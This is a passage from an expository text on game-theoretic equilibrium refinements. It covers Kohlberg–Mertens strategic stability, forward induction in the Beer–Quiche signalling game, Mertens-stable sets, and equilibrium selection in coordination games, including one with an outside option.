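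Part (A) is the iterated dominance requirement in the weakened form Kohlberg and Mertens adopted. Part (B) expresses forward induction, which means interpreting an opponent's past move as part of a sensible plan. Players who expect an equilibrium in the set have no reason to attribute an unexpected move to a strategy that could only have made the player who deviated worse off.

(A) permits the deletion of strategies that are only weakly dominated, whereas (B) requires a strict loss at every equilibrium in the set. Hillas and Kohlberg justify both with the same argument that supports admissibility, which is that a player may have slight doubts about the others. Such doubts might make a strategy attractive if it ties for best at some equilibrium in the set, so the analyst has to keep it.

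The proposition can be applied repeatedly, because the stable set of the smaller game must contain a stable set of any game reached by a further deletion. This gives a test that does not involve trembles. If a series of permitted deletions leads to a game in which none of a component's equilibria is still an equilibrium, the component contains no stable set. A component that passes this test may still contain no stable set, because the condition is necessary but not sufficient.

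### A signalling game

Part (B) can eliminate equilibria that dominance does not. The standard example is the Beer–Quiche game, which Govindan and Wilson use in their 2025 paper. Chance makes a player Weak with probability 0.1 or Strong with probability 0.9. She knows her type and chooses beer or quiche for breakfast. An entrant sees her choice but not her type, and either retreats or fights. The table lists her payoff first.

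| | Entrant retreats | Entrant fights |
|---|---|---|
| **Weak, quiche** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **Weak, beer** | 2, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Strong, quiche** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Strong, beer** | 3, 1 | 1, 0 |

Both types gain 2 if the entrant retreats. Weak gains 1 from quiche and Strong gains 1 from beer. The entrant wants to fight Weak and retreat from Strong.

The game has two components of equilibria. In one, both types have beer and the entrant retreats, but would fight with probability at least 1/2 if he saw quiche. In the other, both have quiche and the entrant retreats, but would fight with probability at least 1/2 if he saw beer. The quiche outcome is odd because Strong gives up her preferred breakfast to avoid looking weak. It is still a sequential equilibrium outcome, because nobody has beer in equilibrium, so the entrant may believe that beer would come from Weak.

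If Weak and Strong are treated as separate players, the game has three players, and each of the entrant's strategies specifies a response to each breakfast. Always retreating strictly dominates always fighting, because Strong is so much more likely than Weak. No other strategy is dominated. Each type might do better with either breakfast, depending on the entrant's strategy, and the entrant might do best by fighting after just one of the breakfasts, depending on which type chooses it. Deleting dominated strategies therefore stops after one step and leaves both components.

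Part (B) rules out the quiche component. At every equilibrium in it, Weak gets 3 and would get at most 2 from beer, so beer is an inferior reply for Weak and can be deleted. Only Strong can then have beer, so fighting after beer and retreating after quiche is weakly dominated by always retreating. Once that plan is also deleted, the entrant always retreats after beer, so Strong gets 3 from beer and at most 2 from quiche. The outcome in which both types have quiche is therefore no longer an equilibrium, and the quiche component contains no stable set. Every game has a component that contains a stable set, so here it must be the beer component.

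Trembles provide a direct check of the result. If both types are equally likely to have beer by mistake, an unexpected beer comes from Strong nine times out of ten, so the entrant retreats. Strong then prefers beer, and the quiche outcome is no longer an equilibrium. The quiche outcome survives only if Weak is at least nine times as likely as Strong to make the mistake. A stable set has to survive all small trembles, so it cannot consist of equilibria with the quiche outcome.

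Part (B) is needed only when the two types are treated as separate players. If one player plans for both types, dominance is enough. Her plan to have beer if Weak and quiche if Strong does strictly worse than a mixture that has quiche whatever her type with probability 3/4 and otherwise gives each type its favourite. Once that plan is eliminated, always retreating weakly dominates fighting only after beer, and the quiche outcome fails as before. Part (B) gives the same answer for both versions of the game.

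In 1987 In-Koo Cho and David Kreps proposed the Intuitive Criterion, a condition for signalling games that follows the same reasoning. It rules out an equilibrium if some type of sender would surely gain from a deviation once the receiver stops attributing that deviation to types that cannot gain from it. According to Govindan and Wilson, stability essentially implies this criterion and the extensions of it that Jeffrey Banks and Joel Sobel published the same year.

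### Why the 1986 definition was not final

The two-point stable set of the T/M/B game violates connectedness, one of Kohlberg and Mertens's own requirements, and Hillas and Kohlberg note that such disconnected sets are common. Stable sets can also violate backward induction. The 1986 paper gives a three-player example due to Faruk Gul. Player 1 can end the game at once for payoffs of (2, 0, 0), or enter a game in which all three players choose simultaneously between two moves. The whole game has only one subgame-perfect equilibrium, that is, one whose strategies also form an equilibrium in the game after entry, but it has a stable set with a different outcome.

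Govindan and Wilson give a numerical example of another failure. Two players take turns, starting with player 1, and each has two chances to stop the game. Player 1's plans are the rows and player 2's are the columns.

| | Stop at first chance | Stop at second chance | Never stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Stop at first chance** | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| **Stop at second chance** | 0, 2 | 3, 0 | 3, 0 |
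| **Never stop** | 0, 2 | 0, 4 | 0, 0 |

In every equilibrium player 1 stops immediately, because player 2 would stop at his first chance with probability at least 2/3. The minimal stable set has two members, one in which player 2 would certainly stop at his first chance and one in which he would stop there with probability 2/3 and otherwise at his second.

Now let player 1, after declining to stop, commit to a mixture of her three plans with probabilities 1 − *δ*, *δ*/4 and 3*δ*/4. This adds only a duplicate strategy, so the stable set stays the same. But in the new tree, for *δ* strictly between 0 and 1, the only sequential equilibrium has player 2 stop at his first chance with probability

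$$\frac{8+\delta}{12-3\delta}.$$

This lies strictly between 2/3 and 1, so the stable set of the new tree contains no sequential equilibrium.

Govindan and Wilson explain such failures in terms of fixed points. Under the 1986 definition, one fixes the trembles and then looks for an equilibrium. In backward induction the relevant trembles can depend on the equilibrium, as they do in a proper equilibrium, where mistakes that lose more payoff are less likely. One then needs an equilibrium and a tremble that fit each other. The two-point set of the T/M/B game may not contain such an equilibrium. Suppose that player 1 trembles mostly towards B when the players are near (T, L) and mostly towards M when they are near (T, R). Her trembles make R better for player 2 near (T, L) and L better near (T, R), so neither point fits its own trembles. If the set is instead the whole segment between the two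 points, and the trembles change continuously along it, then M and B are equally likely at some point. Player 2 is indifferent there, so the equilibrium fits its tremble.

### Repairs

One remedy is to enlarge the class of perturbations. De Stefano Grigis replaces each pure strategy with several perturbed copies, each with its own pattern of mistakes. Every strategy has the same list of patterns, and the player chooses a pattern along with a strategy. If the list includes a pattern for every possible ranking of her strategies, she picks one that makes worse mistakes less likely, which yields a proper equilibrium. Admissibility still holds, because a weakly dominated strategy gets the same patterns as the others and so gains no advantage. Philip Reny had suggested a similar modification in unpublished work, and Hillas and Kohlberg report that Kohlberg and Mertens knew of it.

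Sets defined in this way can change, however, when one player is split into several. In a signalling game by John Hillas, the sender has four types. A sender who controls all four can compare how much each type's mistakes would reduce the payoff and risk the less harmful ones more often. If each type is a separate player, nobody makes this comparison, and the stable sets differ. Mertens held that they should not differ as long as no two of the types move in the same play of the game. De Stefano Grigis proposes a further definition to remove the discrepancy, which tests a set in versions of the game with added strategies and players that should make no difference.

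Hillas (1990), in *On the Definition of the Strategic Stability of Equilibria*, instead perturbed the best-reply correspondence, which assigns to each combination of strategies the players' best replies to it. He concluded that this definition met all of Kohlberg and Mertens's requirements if one measured the size of a perturbation appropriately, and that there was little freedom in choosing the measure. Hillas and Kohlberg later acknowledged a problem with invariance and an error in the proof of the forward-induction properties.

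In papers published in 1989 and 1991, Mertens kept the trembles used in 1986 but changed the condition that a stable set must meet. His definition uses the graph of all pairs consisting of a tremble and an equilibrium of the game perturbed by that tremble. A stable set is the limit, as the trembles vanish, of a connected part of this graph that covers all the small trembles. In the T/M/B game, trembles that favour M are paired only with equilibria near (T, L), and trembles that favour B only with equilibria near (T, R). These two parts of the graph are joined at the trembles that favour neither, which are paired with the whole range of player 2's mixtures. A connected part that covers all the small trembles must include that range, so the Mertens-stable set is the entire segment.

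The chosen part of the graph must also cover the trembles robustly. A map takes each pair in this part to its tremble, and it must be impossible to deform that map into one that misses some trembles while keeping it fixed over the boundary of the space of trembles. In this form the condition would still be sensitive to duplicate strategies, so Mertens formulated it with cohomology, a tool from algebraic topology. In Govindan and Wilson's rough description of the result, the equilibria in the chosen part, each counted as plus or minus one, add up to the same nonzero number for almost all small trembles.

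A Mertens-stable set always contains a proper equilibrium, and therefore satisfies backward induction. The definition meets the six requirements of 1986 and some that Mertens added, including independence from player splitting and the small worlds axiom. Under the small worlds axiom, if some players' payoffs don't depend on what outsiders do, adding the outsiders to the game doesn't change which behaviour among those players is stable. The mathematics in the definition is too difficult for most people who apply game theory.

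### From axioms to stable sets

Kohlberg and Mertens hoped that a few axioms about rational choice would eventually determine the right definition, though they did not feel ready to derive it themselves. In 2006 Govindan and Wilson proved a first result of this kind for all finite games. They showed that if a theory satisfies invariance and strong backward induction, every set of equilibria it selects is stable in the 1986 sense, except that it may not be minimal.

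Strong backward induction builds on quasi-perfect equilibrium, which van Damme introduced in 1984. In a quasi-perfect equilibrium, each player's plan from any point onward is a best reply to slight trembles by the others, and she ignores her own possible later trembles. Under strong backward induction, the selected set must contain, for every pattern of trembles at the individual moves of a tree, a quasi-perfect equilibrium that the pattern generates.

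For two players, the main idea of the proof is to show that a selected set survives trembles towards a mixed strategy $\tau$ by adding $\tau$ to the game as a pure strategy, which invariance allows. In the tree of the new game, each player first decides whether to use the added strategy. The trembles are then chosen so that the player uses $\tau$ by mistake with probability at least *δ*, and any other inferior strategy with probability at most *δ*². As *δ* shrinks, almost all of the player's mistakes consist of playing $\tau$. By strong backward induction, some member of the set withstands these mistakes, as stability requires. Mertens-stable sets satisfy both assumptions, so such theories exist. But strong backward induction already requires robustness to every pattern of trembles at the moves, which is a large part of what the theorem establishes.

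In their 2025 paper Govindan and Wilson need only the ordinary form of backward induction, though they add an axiom and prove the result for a narrower class of games. A solution is a closed, connected set of equilibria, and the axioms are these:

- Every solution contains a quasi-perfect equilibrium of the game's tree.
- Adding weakly dominated strategies leaves the solutions unchanged if the new strategies are strategically irrelevant.
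- Adding players leaves the solutions unchanged for the original players if the newcomers' strategies are strategically irrelevant to them.

The axiom on added strategies has to be narrow, as a reduced version of the T/M/B game shows. Suppose player 1 has only T, so player 2 is indifferent between L and R. Now add a row that pays player 1 less than T does. If the new row pays player 2 the same in both columns, it doesn't affect his choice even when he thinks player 1 might play it by mistake, and the axiom applies. But M pays him 1 in one column and 0 in the other, so even the slightest chance that player 1 plays M breaks the tie. The axiom therefore doesn't cover M, which is strictly dominated but still relevant to player 2's choice.

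Govindan and Wilson derive from these axioms that every solution of a generic game tree contains a Mertens-stable set. The result holds for any finite number of players, provided they remember what they have known and done. Since each solution of such a game has a single outcome, the theory can select only stable outcomes. Mertens's own definition satisfies the axioms.

The Beer–Quiche game shows how backward induction and irrelevant additions work together. Suppose Weak has an extra strategy that replaces both types' choices with fair coin tosses between beer and quiche. Weak gets slightly less from it than from tossing the coin herself, so it is dominated. In a suitable tree, Weak first decides whether to have quiche and, if she declines, chooses between beer and the extra strategy. In the quiche equilibrium, she prefers the extra strategy to beer because it gives her an even chance of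 quiche. If the entrant sees beer, either Strong chose it or it came from a coin toss, in which case Strong is still nine times as likely as Weak. The entrant therefore retreats, and the quiche outcome is ruled out. If Weak and Strong are separate players, backward induction combined with a simpler form of invariance cannot rule it out, because nothing then restricts how likely one type is to make a mistake relative to the other.

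The theorem shows only that a solution contains a stable set, not that it is one. For generic two-player games, an earlier result by Govindan and Wilson closes this gap by adding admissibility, but with more players admissibility is not enough. Requiring solutions to be as small as possible would help, but Govindan and Wilson reject this requirement because it has no basis in how players decide. They also leave open the nongeneric case, which includes the T/M/B game. In that game player 2's tie matters to player 1, which cannot happen in a generic tree.

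Stronger versions of the two axioms about additions, which apply to more games, lead to essential components instead. A component is essential if its index is not zero. The index is a whole number that measures how robustly the component survives perturbations of the equilibrium conditions. Govindan and Wilson prefer stability because essential components can contain equilibria that use weakly dominated strategies.

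The index also makes hyperstable sets easier to find. The definition requires checking every small payoff change in every equivalent game, which is rarely practical. Pahl and Pimienta (2025), in *Robust Equilibria in Generic Extensive-Form Games*, prove that in generic two-player trees a component is hyperstable exactly when its index is nonzero, and they have since extended the result to any number of players. To find the index, it is often enough to know that a strict equilibrium has index +1 and that the indices of all the components of a game add up to +1. In the game from the first section with payoffs (2, 5), (4, 1) and (0, 0), the strict equilibrium (B, L) has index +1, so the other component, in which player 1 plays T, has index 0 and is not hyperstable. Some Mertens-stable sets lie in components with index 0, so an index of 0 does not rule out stability.

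## Coordination games played alone

In the following game, two players gain only if their choices match, and both would rather match on the first action than on the second.

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **B** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Nothing happens before or after the players choose. Both (T, L) and (B, R) are strict equilibria, because a player who deviates alone from (T, L) falls from 3 to 0, and one who deviates alone from (B, R) falls from 1 to 0.

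The game also has a mixed equilibrium. If player 2 plays L with probability *y*, player 1 expects 3*y* from T and 1 − *y* from B, which are equal when *y* = 1/4. The same calculation applies to player 2, so player 1 plays T and player 2 plays L with probability 1/4 each, and they play B and R with probability 3/4 each. The players fail to match with probability 3/8 and earn 3/4 each on average, less than they get from (B, R).

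Iterated dominance eliminates no strategies here. T is the only best reply to L and B is the only best reply to R, so neither dominates the other, and the same holds for player 2's strategies. Myerson and Weibull (2012) observe in *Tenable strategy blocks and settled equilibria* that in such games every combination of strategies is compatible with the players knowing the game and each other's rationality.

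### Three equilibria, three stable sets

Like dominance, trembles rule out neither (T, L) nor (B, R). Suppose each player makes a mistake with probability *δ* and the recommendation is (B, R). Player 2 then plays L with probability at most *δ*, so player 1 gets at least 1 − *δ* from B and at most 3*δ* from T. She still prefers B as long as *δ* is below 1/4, whatever form the mistakes take. For (T, L) the corresponding bound is 3/4. Each equilibrium therefore passes Kohlberg and Mertens's test by itself, and each is a stable set because a single point contains no smaller nonempty set.

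The mixed equilibrium survives for a different reason, which is that the players can adjust their intentions to offset their mistakes. Player 1 has to end up playing T with probability exactly 1/4. If her mistakes lead to T with probability *t*, she must intend T with probability

$$p=\frac{1/4-\delta t}{1-\delta}.$$

With *δ* = 0.01 and *t* = 0.9, for example, *p* is about 0.243. As *δ* shrinks, *p* approaches 1/4 for every *t*, so the perturbed game always has an equilibrium close to the mixed one. The mixed equilibrium is therefore also a stable set. Van Damme reports the same result for the battle of the sexes, a coordination game in which the players disagree about which match is better, under every definition of stability he discusses. Myerson and Weibull add that all three equilibria of a two-by-two coordination game are proper.

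### Why a strict equilibrium always survives

Deleting dominated strategies, in any order, cannot remove a strict equilibrium from a finite game. Every alternative to a player's equilibrium strategy does worse against the opponents' equilibrium strategies, so no alternative can dominate that strategy, even weakly.

Forward induction does not rule out the worse equilibrium, (B, R), either. Under part (B) of Kohlberg and Mertens's proposition, an analyst who is testing an equilibrium may delete strategies that are inferior replies to it. For (B, R), those strategies are T and L. Deleting them removes the better outcome and leaves only (B, R).

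It remains to check trembles. In a game with *n* players, let *d* be the smallest loss that any player suffers by deviating alone from the strict equilibrium, and let *M* be the largest difference between any two of a player's payoffs. If everyone trembles with probability *δ*, all of a player's opponents carry out their equilibrium strategies with probability at least 1 − (*n* − 1)*δ*. A deviation then costs her at least *d*, and in the remaining cases it gains her at most *M*. She therefore has no reason to deviate as long as

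$$(n-1)\,\delta<\frac{d}{d+M}.$$

For (B, R), *d* is 1 and *M* is 3, so the bound is again 1/4. A strict equilibrium with a small *d* can withstand only small trembles, which is all that stability requires. Van Damme concludes that strict equilibria pass every test of self-enforcement that anyone had proposed.

### Regular equilibria and generic payoffs

Mixed equilibria are never strict, so they need another argument. It uses the concept of a regular equilibrium, which Harsanyi introduced in 1973. In any equilibrium, each pure strategy *a* of player *i* either has probability zero or earns exactly the player's equilibrium payoff:

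$$s_i(a)\,\bigl[u_i(a,s_{-i})-u_i(s)\bigr]=0.$$

A player's probabilities add up to one, so one unknown and one equation per player are redundant. Dropping them leaves as many equations as unknowns. An equilibrium is regular if the matrix of partial derivatives of these equations has a nonzero determinant there.

In the game above, write *x* for the probability of T and *y* for the probability of L. The equations become

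$$x(1-x)(4y-1)=0,\qquad y(1-y)(4x-1)=0,$$

and the determinant is

$$(1-2x)(1-2y)(4x-1)(4y-1)-16\,xy(1-x)(1-y).$$

It equals 9 at (T, L), 1 at (B, R) and −9/16 at the mixed equilibrium, so all three equilibria are regular. Their indices are the signs of these numbers, +1, +1 and −1, which add up to +1, as they must.

If the determinant is nonzero, the implicit function theorem implies that the equilibrium moves only slightly when payoffs change slightly. Trembles amount to a small change in payoffs, because a player who intends one strategy but occasionally carries out another gets a slightly different expected payoff. The perturbed game therefore has an equilibrium near each regular equilibrium of the original game, so every regular equilibrium is a stable set by itself.

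Harsanyi proved that almost all normal-form games have only regular equilibria. So if the payoffs in every cell are drawn independently from a continuous distribution, stability removes no equilibrium, with probability one. Iterated weak dominance removes none either. A strategy that is only weakly dominated must tie somewhere with the strategy that dominates it. If the dominating strategy is a mixture, adjusting its weights slightly usually breaks the tie, and the exceptions require payoffs to coincide. With generic payoffs, every weakly dominated strategy is therefore also strictly dominated, and no equilibrium uses it.

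The number of surviving equilibria can be large. According to van Damme, a generic game with *k* pure equilibria has at least *k* − 1 mixed ones. A coordination game can have many more. If we add a third action on which the players can match for 2 each, the game has seven equilibria, one supported on each nonempty subset of the three actions. All seven are regular and therefore stable.

### Where stability has room to work

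Van Damme cautions that Harsanyi's theorem may have limited value for games that start out as trees. In a tree, several plans can lead to the same endpoint, so the same payoffs appear in several cells of the normal form. In the first section's game, for example, T gives payoffs of (2, 5) whatever player 2 does, while B gives (4, 1) against L and (0, 0) against R.

Stability rules out the equilibria with T because R is weakly dominated. If player 2's payoff at (T, R) rises from 5 to 5.01, player 2 strictly prefers R when player 1 plays T. Player 1 strictly prefers T when player 2 plays R, so (T, R) becomes a strict equilibrium, which dominance arguments can no longer remove.

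But this change is impossible in the tree, because T ends the game before player 2 moves. (T, L) and (T, R) are therefore the same outcome and must have the same payoffs. The tie remains however one varies the payoffs at the endpoints. Stability can eliminate equilibria only in games with ties of some kind. Ties are common in trees, and they also occur in some games without stages, such as elections in which a single vote rarely affects the result.

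### Kohlberg and Mertens on choosing between 3 and 1

Kohlberg and Mertens knew that their theory rules out neither (T, L) nor (B, R). *Rooted Potential and Static Stability in Games* (Milchtaich, 2023) reports that they said they had nothing to say about the distinction. They thought it belonged to the bargaining before play, and hence to cooperative game theory, which studies the agreements that groups of players can reach.

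This fits the distinction between refinement and selection. It is fair to ask why anyone would recommend (B, R), but that is separate from whether the players would follow the recommendation.

In the 3/1 game, bargaining beforehand looks likely to work. A player who planned to play B would want her opponent to play R, so she would gain nothing by falsely announcing T. Robert Aumann argued in 1990 that talk is not always so useful. Van Damme discusses his argument using a version of the stag hunt, a coordination game in which the better equilibrium is also the riskier one:

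| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **B** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

A player who intends to play B gets 3 if her opponent plays L and only 2 if he plays R. She therefore wants him to play L whatever she plans to do herself. She would announce T in either case, so the announcement gives him no information. Aumann concluded that communication before play cannot create trust that was not already there. If the choice of equilibrium is left to pre-play bargaining, whoever studies the bargaining therefore still has a real problem to solve.

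### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

The two most familiar criteria for choosing between strict equilibria are payoff dominance and risk dominance. One equilibrium payoff-dominates another if every player gets more in it. Risk dominance compares equilibria by how confident the players have to be that the others will play their part.

For two players with two strategies each, let $a_i$ be what player *i* loses by deviating alone from (T, L), and let $b_i$ be what she loses by deviating alone from (B, R). She is indifferent between her strategies when her opponent plays his part of (T, L) with probability

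$$\frac{b_i}{a_i+b_i}.$$

The lower this number, the less trust she needs to play for (T, L). Harsanyi and Selten say that (T, L) risk-dominates (B, R) if the two players' numbers add up to less than 1. This is equivalent to $a_1a_2>b_1b_2$. It is also equivalent to (T, L) being the best reply for both players over a larger area of belief pairs than (B, R). In the 3/1 game, (T, L) is the best reply for both players if each gives the other's first action a probability above 1/4. This region covers 9/16 of all pairs of beliefs, while the corresponding region for (B, R) covers 1/16.

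The two games that Hillas and Kohlberg use to argue for invariance show how differently the criteria behave. The first is a stag hunt that pays (9, 9) at (T, L) and (8, 8) at (B, R). After a mismatch, the player who chose the second action gets 7 and the other gets 0. Subtracting 7 from a player's payoff whenever the opponent chooses his first action gives the second game, which pays (2, 2) at (T, L), (8, 8) at (B, R) and zero to both players elsewhere. In both games, T is player 1's best reply when L has probability above 4/5.

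| Game | T is best if L has probability above | Payoff-dominant | Product of losses at (T, L) and at (B, R) | Risk-dominant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3 and 1, 1 | 1/4 | (T, L) | 9 and 1 | (T, L) |
| Stag hunt, 9, 9 and 8, 8 | 4/5 | (T, L) | 4 and 64 | (B, R) |
| Transformed, 2, 2 and 8, 8 | 4/5 | (B, R) | 4 and 64 | (B, R) |

The payoff-dominant equilibrium changes, but the risk-dominant one does not. Risk dominance depends on each player's loss from deviating, which is the difference between two payoffs against the same choice by the opponent, so the 7 cancels out.

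Harsanyi and Selten included this property among the axioms from which they derived risk dominance. The other axioms are that exactly one of three verdicts applies to every game (one equilibrium dominates, the other does, or neither does); that neither dominates in a symmetric game where the players prefer different equilibria; and that making an equilibrium more attractive to one player counts in its favour. In a battle of the sexes with payoffs (3, 1) and (1, 3), for example, both products are 3 and neither equilibrium dominates. If player 1's payoff in the first equilibrium were 4 instead of 3, the product would be 4 and that equilibrium would dominate.

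The invariance argument therefore works against payoff dominance but not against risk dominance. Risk dominance is left out because it applies to players who think that either equilibrium might be played and have not settled on one, whereas a test of self-enforcement starts with one equilibrium that the players expect. A player who hears (T, L) recommended in the stag hunt should comply if she is more than 80 percent sure that her opponent will. Whether she is that sure depends on facts that are not in the payoff table. Hillas and Kohlberg say that (B, R) seems likely if players in general tend to play safe, and (T, L) if they tend to coordinate on efficient outcomes.

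### Harsanyi and Selten's theory of selection

Van Damme traces Harsanyi and Selten's theory to three postulates: the recommendation is unique, is self-enforcing, and depends only on the mathematical structure of the game.

Under the postulates, structure alone determines the solution, so a symmetric game must have a symmetric solution. In the battle of the sexes with payoffs (3, 1) and (1, 3), the only symmetric equilibrium is mixed. Each player plays her favourite with probability 3/4 and earns 3/4 on average. Each would do better in either pure equilibrium, even the one she likes less, but nothing in the structure of the game favours one pure equilibrium over the other.

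When payoff dominance and risk dominance conflict, Harsanyi and Selten prioritize payoff dominance, assuming that rational players can rely on collective rationality. Their theory thus selects (T, L) in the stag hunt and (B, R) in the transformed game, although each player faces the same decision problem in both. Van Damme finds their arguments for this ranking not fully convincing. The ranking is also hard to reconcile with their own axiom that risk dominance should depend only on best replies.

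Other parts of Harsanyi and Selten's theory conflict with Kohlberg and Mertens's requirements. The theory gives every action the same small probability of error, so listing a strategy twice doubles the chance that it is played by mistake, which can change what an opponent should do. Van Damme also reports a game in which the theory's solution uses a dominated strategy. A more fundamental disagreement concerns context, because under Kohlberg and Mertens's conditions an outside option can determine which equilibrium of a coordination game the players should expect.

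### Adding up incentives to move

Milchtaich's criterion, static stability, selects (T, L) in the 3/1 game without comparing the players' welfare in the two equilibria. It uses the sum of the players' changes in payoff from their own moves when they switch strategies one at a time. From (B, R) to (T, L), the first player to move loses 1 and the second gains 3, for a total of +2. In the opposite direction, the total is −2. An equilibrium is globally stable if the total for moving away from it, averaged over all orders in which the players could move, is negative for every destination. Of these two equilibria, only (T, L) meets this condition.

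Better payoffs for everyone are not what matters. Milchtaich compares two stag hunts in which the totals are the same as in the 3/1 game:

| First game | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | 3, 3 | −1, 0 |
| **B** | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

| Second game | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | 0, 0 | 0, −3 |
| **B** | −3, 0 | 1, 1 |

(T, L) is globally stable in both games, even though both players prefer (B, R) in the second. In symmetric two-by-two games, global stability always agrees with risk dominance. In Hillas and Kohlberg's stag hunt, when play moves from (T, L) to (B, R), the first player to switch loses 2 and the other player gains 8, so only (B, R) can be globally stable.

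Milchtaich (2020), in *Static Stability in Games*, acknowledges that static stability requires more than self-enforcement. Players must sometimes make moves that lower their own payoffs, and one player's gain must be comparable with another's loss. Asymmetric games show why comparability matters. Suppose that (T, L) pays (6, 1), (B, R) pays (3, 3) and a mismatch pays nothing. Averaged over the two orders in which the players can move, static stability depends on the sums of the payoffs, 7 and 6, which favour (T, L). Measuring player 2's payoffs in units half as large leaves preferences unchanged, but the equilibria now pay (6, 2) and (3, 6), and the sums, 8 and 9, favour (B, R). Risk dominance depends on the products, which are 6 and 9 before the change and 12 and 18 after it, so it favours (B, R) in both cases.

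Milchtaich acknowledges that the comparison conflicts with the usual view that payoffs merely represent preferences, and suggests that monetary incentives may sometimes provide a common scale. He supports his assumptions by showing that, in several classes of games, the resulting definition coincides with established ones, including that of an evolutionarily stable strategy, which a population can keep using even when a small group tries something else.

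### Doubts about the mixed equilibrium

Many people who accept that both strict equilibria are self-enforcing would still reject the mixed one. One of the two complaints Harsanyi and Selten distinguish is that a player has no positive reason to randomize as the equilibrium prescribes, since each of her strategies earns the same expected payoff. Harsanyi had answered this by supposing that each player has a little private information about her own payoffs.

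A simple version works as follows. In the 3/1 game, give each player a small bonus *εt* for choosing the first action, where *t* is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1 and only that player knows it. Each player then chooses the first action if her *t* is high enough. In the equilibrium near the mixed one, this happens with probability

$$\frac{1-\varepsilon}{4-\varepsilon},$$

which approaches 1/4 as *ε* shrinks. Nobody randomizes, and almost every player strictly prefers what she does. The probabilities describe only what her opponent cannot know about her. Noise that leaves players unsure about each other's payoffs through a common source has quite different effects, which a later section takes up.

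The other complaint is harder to answer. If a player's belief differs even slightly from 1/4, one of her actions becomes strictly better. Suppose two large groups play the game with each other and 26 percent of the column players choose L. T then earns 0.78 on average and B earns 0.74, so row players have reason to switch to T, which makes L more attractive to column players. Van Damme points out that none of the stability concepts captures this difference between strict and mixed equilibria. They require an equilibrium to exist near the original one after a perturbation, but this does not imply that players would reach it.

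Myerson and Weibull's definition of a settled equilibrium, which is based on conventions, excludes the mixed equilibrium. A block is a set of strategies for each player that people might treat as the conventional ones. It is tenable if no strategy outside it does better when almost everyone considers only the strategies in the block and the population as a whole is in equilibrium. A settled equilibrium uses only strategies from a tenable block that contains no smaller tenable block. In the 3/1 game, T and L form such a block, and so do B and R. The mixed equilibrium uses all four strategies, and the block with all four contains these two smaller blocks, so both strict equilibria are settled and the mixed one is not.

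Persistent equilibrium, an older concept that Ehud Kalai and Dov Samet proposed in 1984, has the same effect here, but it is sensitive to details that should not matter. Myerson and Weibull take a coordination game that pays (1, 1) for either match and replace one of the two mismatches with a round of matching pennies, a zero-sum game in which each player's expected payoff is 0. Every equilibrium of the enlarged game is persistent, including the mixed one, which is still not settled.

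The concept of settled equilibrium assumes that people play the game often, in a culture where they know how others have played it. Myerson and Weibull allow that the mixed equilibrium may be a reasonable prediction for rational players who meet once and share no such history. Carlsson and Wichardt (2019), in *Strict Incentives and Strategic Uncertainty*, object that this approach assumes some coordination on an equilibrium from the start. They instead recommend a set of pure strategies to each player, which must contain exactly the strategies that could be best replies if the player slightly doubts that the others will comply. In the 3/1 game, either strict equilibrium meets this requirement, but so does the set of all four strategies, which gives the players no guidance.

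Sustainability also rules out the mixed equilibrium. Myerson suggested the idea in 1996, and Josef Hofbauer formalized it by defining an equilibrium as sustainable if adding or deleting strategies that are inferior replies to it can make it the game's only equilibrium. (B, R) is sustainable because deleting T and L leaves no other equilibrium, and (T, L) is sustainable for the same reason when B and R are deleted. The mixed equilibrium is not sustainable because adding or deleting inferior replies does not change its index of −1, and a game's only equilibrium must have index +1. Srihari Govindan, Rida Laraki and Lucas Pahl proved that, for generic games, the sustainable equilibria are exactly those with index +1.

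A player who expects the mixed equilibrium gains nothing by deviating, whatever equilibria a related game may have, so the reason for demanding sustainability must come from outside a single play of the game. Pahl and Pimienta mention two sources of support. Andrew McLennan has argued on experimental and theoretical grounds for selecting equilibria with index +1. Stefano Demichelis and Klaus Ritzberger used the index to derive a necessary condition for an equilibrium to attract nearby play when people adjust their behaviour over time, and an isolated equilibrium with index −1 fails it. Since (T, L) and (B, R) both have index +1, the index doesn't settle the choice between 3 and 1.

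## A coordination game with an outside option

When the 3/1 game is played on its own, both of its strict equilibria are stable. This changes if player 1 can first take an outside option that ends the game and pays both players 2. If she declines it, player 2 learns that she has entered, and they play the 3/1 game. In the normal form, T is the plan to take the option, M is the plan to enter and choose the first action, and B is the plan to enter and choose the second.

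| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **T** (take the option) | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| **M** (enter, first action) | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **B** (enter, second action) | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

(M, L) is a strict equilibrium. In another component of equilibria, player 1 takes the outside option T because she doubts that player 2 would play L. If he plays L with probability *y*, M gives her an expected payoff of 3*y*, so T, which gives her 2, is a best reply as long as *y* is at most 2/3. Backward induction does not rule this component out, because (B, R) is also an equilibrium of the game after entry and gives player 1 only 1. If she expects that equilibrium, she should take the outside option.

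### Three deletions

B never earns more than 1, so T strictly dominates it. Once B is gone, L weakly dominates R, because the two tie against T and L earns player 2 three points more against M. Once R is gone, M earns 3 and strictly dominates T, which leaves only (M, L).

Each deletion matches a step in the players' reasoning. When player 2 moves, he knows that player 1 has turned down a certain payoff of 2. Doing that and then playing B would make no sense, so she must intend to play M, and his best reply is L. Player 1 can work this out before she moves, so she enters. This is forward induction, because player 2 infers the rest of her plan from her decision to enter. As Hillas and Kohlberg point out, it doesn't matter whether she has already chosen between M and B or is about to.

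Player 2's inference is the most questionable step. If he was sure that player 1 would take the option, her entry shows that he was wrong about something, possibly her rationality. But he does not need much confidence in the inference, because L earns him more than R as long as he thinks an entrant plays M with probability above 1/4.

Trembles give the same threshold. If player 1 enters only by mistake, player 2 prefers R only when mistakes towards B are more than three times as likely as mistakes towards M. When they are less than three times as likely, he plays L, and player 1 then wants to enter. Entering on purpose cannot make him willing to play R, because she would never choose B, which is strictly dominated, and choosing M only makes L more attractive. The component with T therefore contains no stable set, as Proposition 6 also implies.

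### What the option has to be worth

Without the option, B is player 1's best reply to R, and no strategy guarantees her more than the 1 she gets from that reply. The option makes B irrational because it gives her more than B ever could. (B, R) is therefore a strict equilibrium only when the 3/1 game stands alone. In the larger game, player 1 would leave (B, R) for the option, and (T, R) replaces it as an equilibrium. (T, R) is vulnerable to weak dominance because player 2 gets 2 from either column when player 1 plays T.

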